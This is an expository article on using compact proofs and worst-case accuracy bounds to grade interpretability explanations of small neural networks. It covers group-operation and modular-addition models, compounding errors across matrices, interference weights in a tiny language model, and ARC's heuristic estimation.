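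Another example comes from networks that learn to combine two elements of a mathematical group, such as two ways of rearranging five objects. Researchers had published conflicting explanations of how they work. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turned two explanations into proofs about the same network. For each pair of elements, a program computed how far the right answer's score would lead the others if the explanation were exact, and how far the real network's scores could differ from those ideal scores. It certified the pair if the lead was larger. The paper's own explanation gave an accuracy bound of 100%, and an earlier one gave 0%.

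At 100%, a guarantee about the average is also a guarantee for each input, because even one error would lower the average. The 0% is harder to interpret. The earlier explanation, as the researchers stated it, leaves too much unspecified to prove that the network works, but someone might still write a better proof from the same idea. The comparison also covers only one example network, although the paper's own explanation gave informative bounds for most of the networks tested.

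Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use the same dispute to introduce their survey of the qualities that make an explanation of a network good. Drawing on the philosophy of science, they compare four approaches and conclude that compact proofs are promising because such proofs account for many of these qualities. Jaburi has a stake in this conclusion, having written the text of one of the main proofs in Gross and colleagues' study.

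Gross sees a practical use for such a grade when AI systems write the explanations. His example was OpenAI's early attempt to have GPT-4 label another model's neurons, where it was hard to tell how far to trust the labels. One can measure a proof's length and the tightness of its bound, and a system optimising its explanations can't improve either just by sounding convincing.

### When there is nothing more to understand

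The looseness of a bound measures understanding only among proofs of similar length. Brute force gives a perfect bound without any understanding. Across all the team's proofs, those that used more understanding had worse bounds because they were also shorter. One therefore has to judge an explanation by both the length of its proof and the tightness of its bound, and there is no fixed rule for weighing one against the other.

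The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the study, has proposed measuring both in bits. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* adds up how much an explanation assumes and how surprising the behaviour still is once one accepts it. Its example is a logic circuit with eight inputs that always outputs TRUE. Without an explanation, the 256 correct outputs count as 256 bits of surprise. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, brings the total down to about 107 bits. A complete explanation, which uses the fact that half of the circuit is the exact opposite of the other half, brings it down to 23 bits.

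ARC also has a more serious objection, which is that a proof has to allow for every way in which the parts of a network might interact, including interactions that have nothing to do with the behaviour in question. Often these interactions have no pattern, and the absence of a pattern is very hard to prove. For example, nobody has proved that the digits of π contain each numeral equally often, though almost everyone expects it. A loose bound may therefore mean either that the researchers have missed something or that the leftover parts are harmless noise. This weakens the claim that looseness measures ignorance, and it led ARC to conclude that proofs will not work for large networks.

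Its alternative is to assume that there is no pattern until someone points one out, and to make the best estimate on that basis. This method estimates that about one in ten digits of π is a 0. For the model that finds the largest number, an analysis that roughly follows the cubic proof gives estimates much closer to the true accuracy than any of the shorter proofs' bounds. But an estimate can be too high, and it changes if someone finds a pattern the researchers overlooked. It also doesn't certify any individual sequence. If the model makes an unexpected error on one sequence in ten million, the estimate can be almost exactly right without revealing the error, whereas the cubic proof is certain to leave that sequence uncertified.

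## Many small errors: why worst-case bounds become empty and what restores them

A worst-case proof must allow for the largest error that each unexplained part of a network could cause. Even if each of these errors is tiny, their sum can exceed what the explanation guarantees, which is a large part of why worst-case proofs have been limited to small networks.

### One hundred small terms

Suppose an explanation guarantees that the right answer leads by 4 points, and leaves out 100 terms that each add or subtract 0.1. If all of them subtract, they take away 10 points and the answer is wrong, so a worst-case bound can't certify it. If the signs are independent and equally likely to be plus or minus, the total has a standard deviation of only 0.1 × √100 = 1, and a loss of 4 points is very unlikely. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of independent terms, limits the probability.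 For n terms of size ε and a lead of m,

probability that the terms wipe out the lead ≤ exp(−m² / (2nε²)).

Here the limit is exp(−8), or about 0.0003. The actual probability is about 0.00004, because at least 70 of the 100 signs would have to be negative.

As with the 10,000 small pushes in the weight-ablation example, the gap between the worst total and a typical one grows with the number of terms. With 10,000 terms, the worst-case bound is informative only if each term is smaller than 0.0004. If the terms were 25 times that size but had independent signs, their sum would have a standard deviation of 1.

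The network's weights are fixed, so each input determines every sign, and only the choice of input is random. The signs are "independent" if they vary from input to input like separate coin tosses. In that case, the terms outweigh the lead on a fraction 0.00004 of inputs, but independence is a strong condition and hard to prove. If one knows only that no two terms are correlated, Cantelli's inequality limits the fraction to at most 1 in 17, or about 6%.

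Now suppose that all 100 signs are negative on one input in a million and behave like coin tosses on the rest. The network gets that input badly wrong, but the correlation between each pair of terms is only about one millionth, which would take around a trillion inputs to detect. Running the network on a few million inputs would probably reveal the failure, among about 40 ordinary failures per million inputs.

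Resampling finds the bad combination, in which all 100 terms are negative, only if the terms all take their values from the same random input. The combination then appears once in a million draws, compared with about once in 10³⁰ when each term takes its value from a separate input, as causal scrubbing does for parts that a hypothesis treats as unrelated.

### Errors that multiply

Errors can also pass through several matrices in a row, and then the worst cases multiply. Gross and colleagues ran into this with their transformers that find the largest of four numbers. The table of how much attention each token draws is the product of four smaller matrices. A singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. In this table, the first pattern, which is that larger numbers draw more attention, is about 620 times as strong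 as the second.

A proof that first multiplies the four matrices together can show that the rest of the table hardly matters. To save computation, a shorter proof has to work with the matrices separately. It removes the main patterns from each one and bounds the effect of the product of the four leftover matrices.

The relevant quantity is the largest difference between two entries in the same row of that product, since this is the most by which the leftovers can change the attention one token draws relative to another. In the model the team studied most closely, the true value is 1.85. For comparison, a token draws about 7 more than the number just below it. (The model later divides these scores by √32, which turns the 7 into the 1.24 mentioned earlier.)

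| How to limit the leftovers | Limit | In steps from one number to the next |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| "Max row-diff" on a product of two parts | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Largest singular value of the whole product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Largest singular values of the four matrices, multiplied | 43 | 6 |
| "Max row-diff" through all four matrices | 97 | 14 |
| Overall sizes of the four matrices, multiplied | 2,732 | 390 |

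The tokens are numbers from 0 to 63, so a bound that allows an error of 390 steps guarantees nothing. If the error can be up to 14 steps, we can guarantee that the larger of two tokens gets more attention only if they are at least about 14 apart. The last two methods also need the least compute, because their compute grows only in proportion to the number of weights.

The third and fourth rows show why the bound is loose. A matrix's largest singular value is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. For the four leftover matrices, these values are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, which multiply to roughly 30. The actual product of the matrices lengthens a vector by a factor of at most 7.6. It would reach 30 only if the vector that each matrix stretches most came out pointing in the direction that the next matrix stretches most. A proof that uses only these four values has to allow for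 that alignment, and each additional matrix multiplies the bound by another factor.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up from layer to layer. They also checked whether these leftovers are just noise. The entries of the four matrices look close to normally distributed, but when the team replaced them with random draws from the same distributions, the largest difference averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. The real matrices gave 1.85, about four standard deviations higher.

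The larger errors cluster where both tokens are large numbers. The team guesses that training left them there because a large maximum tends to exceed the second-largest value by more. So the leftovers looked random but had some structure, and treating them as random would have underestimated their largest effect by almost 30%.

### Two ways to tighten the sum

Gross and colleagues call the adjustment that raised their average accuracy bound from 34.9% to 70.2% the "mean+diff" trick. Let f(x, y) and g(y, z) be two contributions to the right answer's lead, where x is the maximum, y a wrong answer and z the last token. Checking every triple takes 64³, or 262,144, steps. Checking pairs takes 2 × 64², or 8,192. The obvious bound from pairs is

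min (f + g) ≥ min f + min g,

but the two minima on the right may occur at different values of y. The trick takes the average of g over z, written ḡ(y), and moves it across before minimising:

min over x, y, z of [f(x, y) + g(y, z)] ≥ min over x, y of [f(x, y) + ḡ(y)] + min over y, z of [g(y, z) − ḡ(y)].

Adding ḡ in one bracket and subtracting it in the other leaves the total unchanged, so the bound is still valid. If g never differs from ḡ by more than ε, the bound is within 2ε of the true minimum, however much f and ḡ vary with y. Any function of y could replace ḡ and the bound would still be valid, but a poor choice would make it looser.

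The "max row-diff" trick uses the fact that adding the same amount to every score in a row has no effect on attention. Singular values measure that irrelevant change along with everything else. For a row of numbers a and a matrix B, the trick uses only differences:

largest difference within aB ≤ sum over k of |aₖ| × (largest difference within row k of B).

Take a = (1, 1) and let B have rows (5, 4) and (9, 9). Then aB is (14, 13), whose entries differ by 1, and the formula also gives 1. Using the largest singular value of B, about 14.2, gives a bound of about 28. The formula still takes the worst pair of entries in each row of B separately, so if the rows are (2, 0) and (0, 2), it gives 4 when the true difference is 0.

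Gross and colleagues used it in "low-rank" proofs, which compute a few strong patterns in a table exactly and bound the rest. The table D gives the last token's direct effect on the answer.

| Table split into a few patterns and a leftover | Bound with max row-diff | Bound with singular values only |
|---|---|---|
| Attention scores | 67.5% | 28.4% |
| D | 63.3% | 0.0003% |
| Both | 61.0% | 0.0003% |

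A bound of 0.0003% certifies about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. Only 64 sequences repeat one number four times, and the models reliably copy about 57 of the 64 numbers, so the proof probably certifies little beyond those repeated sequences.

For models this small, the low-rank proofs don't save any computation. The one for the attention scores takes about 2²² operations, compared with 2²¹ for the version that multiplies the matrices out. It would take fewer operations only in larger models. Using the low-rank method for all four attention matrices lowers the bound to 31.6%. The researchers found no equivalent shortcut for the table that does the copying, and they think this is partly because they don't understand how that table works in enough detail.

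### Explaining how the neurons fit together

Both tricks rearrange the leftovers without explaining any more of them. Two studies of other small networks tightened their bounds by finding more structure.

The first concerns the networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible input pairs. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that such a network turns each rearrangement into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and converts the product back into an answer. They did not work out how the network's ReLU neurons carry out the multiplication. Other researchers then noticed that each neuron responds identically to whole families of rearrangements, and built a different explanation on that. The proof based on this second explanation gave the 0% bound in *Towards a unified and verified understanding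 of group-operation networks*. For example, under this explanation a neuron's output weights must be lower for some answers than for others, but the size of the difference is not specified, so the proof had to assume the worst values.

The paper's own explanation starts from five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. Each rearrangement of the five objects corresponds to a rotation or reflection that rearranges these points. The network has at least one neuron for every ordered pair of points, or 25 neurons in the simplest case. A new input moves the points, but the set of pairs stays the same, so the neurons contribute the same terms in a different order. In an ideal version of the network, the right answer therefore leads by the same margin on all 14,400 inputs, and one run is enough to find that margin. The proof then only has to bound how far the real network departs from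 the ideal one.

The older explanation gave no accuracy guarantee for any of the 100 trained networks. The new one guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds to run every input. The time saved grows with the number of rearrangements, because the computation required grows with the square of that number instead of its cube.

Across all 100 networks the bound averaged 50.4%, and most results were close to either 100% or 0%. In 45 networks, the researchers found that the explanation didn't hold, because either some pairs of points had no neuron or the neurons did not share a common reference direction. The bound averaged close to 0% for these networks and 91.7% for the other 55. Yet all 100 networks answered correctly on every input. A bound of 0% here meant that the researchers had misdescribed the network, and it didn't measure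 how well the network worked.

Both earlier sets of observations about single neurons were correct, although Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the two mechanisms mutually inconsistent. The paper proves that a neuron's input weights fit the new description exactly when they fit both of the old ones. The earlier accounts lacked a precise description of how the neurons combine, and without one a proof has to give each neuron a separate worst case. Ordinary interventions did not expose this gap. When the researchers took a network for which the family-based explanation cannot be true and repeated the experiments that had supported it, the results again favored that explanation.

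The second study, *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), is about networks that add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier researchers had described the MLP block's inputs and outputs as waves of a few frequencies, but they could confirm this only by running every pair of numbers.

Yip and colleagues worked out what the individual neurons do. Apart from scale, a neuron with main frequency k and phase φ outputs ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] when the inputs are a and b, and it changes the score of each answer c in proportion to cos(kc + 2φ). The output phase is almost exactly double the input phase, and the phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons therefore approximates an integral, with each neuron supplying one rectangle under a curve:

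∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)), for φ from −π to π.

The result is largest when c is the right answer.

This gives a bound on the error that takes little compute. The ReLU splits into a linear part, which is easy to handle separately, and an absolute value. For the absolute-value part, the curve's slope is never more than 2, so within each rectangle the height can be wrong by at most twice the distance from φ. That limit is the same for every a, b and c, so one pass over the neurons covers all 3,481 inputs.

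| Frequency | True error, as a share of the integral's typical size | Proved limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 70% |
| 18 | 3% | 49% |
| 21 | 5% | 54% |
| 22 | 3% | 48% |

The limits are 11 to 16 times too large, for the same reason as in the hundred-term example. In the real network, an excess at one rectangle partly cancels a shortfall at its neighbour, but the proof adds their sizes. Yip and colleagues know about the cancellation but found no efficient way to calculate it. Their limits also apply to only one step of the computation and do not guarantee any level of accuracy.

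In 100 of the 151 trained networks, every neuron had matching input and output frequencies. These 100 networks gave 358 combinations of network and frequency. In 295 of those combinations, the true errors were all below 10%. For these 295, the median proved limit was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive limit.

The study also has a real example of small terms that line up on particular inputs. A single frequency accounts for more than 96% of the variation in most neurons' inputs, but the remaining variation also matters. The main mechanism's output is multiplied by |cos(k(a − b)/2)|, which is close to zero for some pairs of inputs, so on those pairs the main frequency barely separates the right answer from the wrong ones. In about 84% of neurons across the trained networks, the second-strongest frequency is twice the first. Its contribution is proportional to −cos(k(a − b)), so it supports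 the right answer most strongly on the pairs where the main mechanism is weakest.

Without this correction, the account of the main mechanism explains 86% of the variation in the network's scores, while a simpler formula that omits the fading factor explains 98%. The alignment helps the network here, but a method that assumed random signs for the small terms would miss it completely whether it helped or did harm.

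### Interference in a small language model

Language models may have much less tidy structure than networks trained on arithmetic. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) examined the small interactions in a one-layer model they had trained at Anthropic. The model has 2.9 million weights, far fewer than any deployed model. Its components communicate through a residual stream of only 256 numbers, so even unrelated components end up connected. The team calculated all 331 million direct connections, or "virtual weights", among tokens, positions, MLP features and possible next tokens. An interference weight is a virtual weight that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

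In the clearest example, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions" as the next token, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. So the connection can only do harm, though it does very little because other paths outweigh it.

The same token appears in ACETYLCHOLINE, which the model completes correctly with "E". Three paths contribute to that prediction, one directly from the token, one through attention and one through the MLP block. Each gives its highest score to a different wrong continuation: " Mrs", "ely" and "ATION". "E" has the highest total score because all three paths score it fairly highly. A proof that took the worst wrong answer for each path separately and added the results would fail on this word.

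Some of the connections also cancel each other. One feature, active mainly at line breaks in computer code, receives information about position by two routes. When one contribution goes up, the other goes down by almost the same amount, so their sum is roughly constant. Bounding each route separately would count two large effects, even though their combined effect is small.

Turner and colleagues scored every virtual weight by how much it changes the model's predictions, averaged over 537 million tokens. Removing the 70% with the smallest effect raised the loss by only about 0.01 from 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Most virtual weights, even taken together, therefore have little effect on the model's predictions on ordinary text.

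They are not simply noise, however. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% reduced the loss on average and 12.7% were dead. The harmful ones in the sample raised the loss about a thirteenth as much as the helpful ones reduced it. The benefit is also spread widely. The team estimates that 2.4% of the connections provide 90% of it and 13.6% provide 99%. That 13.6% is about 45 million connections, many times the number of weights in the original model, so an explanation that listed them all would be longer than the network itself.

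The evidence is weaker for larger models. Anthropic's researchers had earlier found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. They suggested, but did not test, that these connections were also interference. Such a connection has no effect on the text they examined, but a proof that covers every input must either show that the two features can never be active together or allow for the harm if they are. Even a million independently drawn examples without a joint activation would only limit the frequency of joint activation to about three in a million.

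The pruning results have the same limitation. A connection that matters on one token in ten billion has about a 5% chance of mattering even once in 537 million tokens, so it would probably be among the first removed. Removing all the weak connections together also tests only one combination, and Goodfire's adversarial masks showed that other combinations can be much worse.

### Estimating instead of proving

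*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) sets out the rule behind the estimates that ARC prefers to proofs. Unless someone has pointed out a relation between two quantities X and Y, one estimates the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y. For the hundred terms, this gives a failure rate of about 0.00004 without proving that the signs are independent, and Gross and colleagues mention it as a possible way around compounding errors. But no known procedure has all the properties that Christiano and colleagues want from such estimates, and they expect that even valid arguments will sometimes make an estimate worse. The method can also assign probability 1 to a false conclusion. In their example, treating "x is prime" and "x + 1 is prime" as independent implies with probability 1 that there are infinitely many such pairs, but 2 and 3 are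 the only pair, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The probability allows for chance but not for a relation nobody has noticed, and a failure on a rare input may depend on such a relation. In the hundred-term example, the method puts the chance that all the signs are negative at about one in 10³⁰ when it is really one in a million, and the estimate stays there until someone discovers what the terms have in common on that input.
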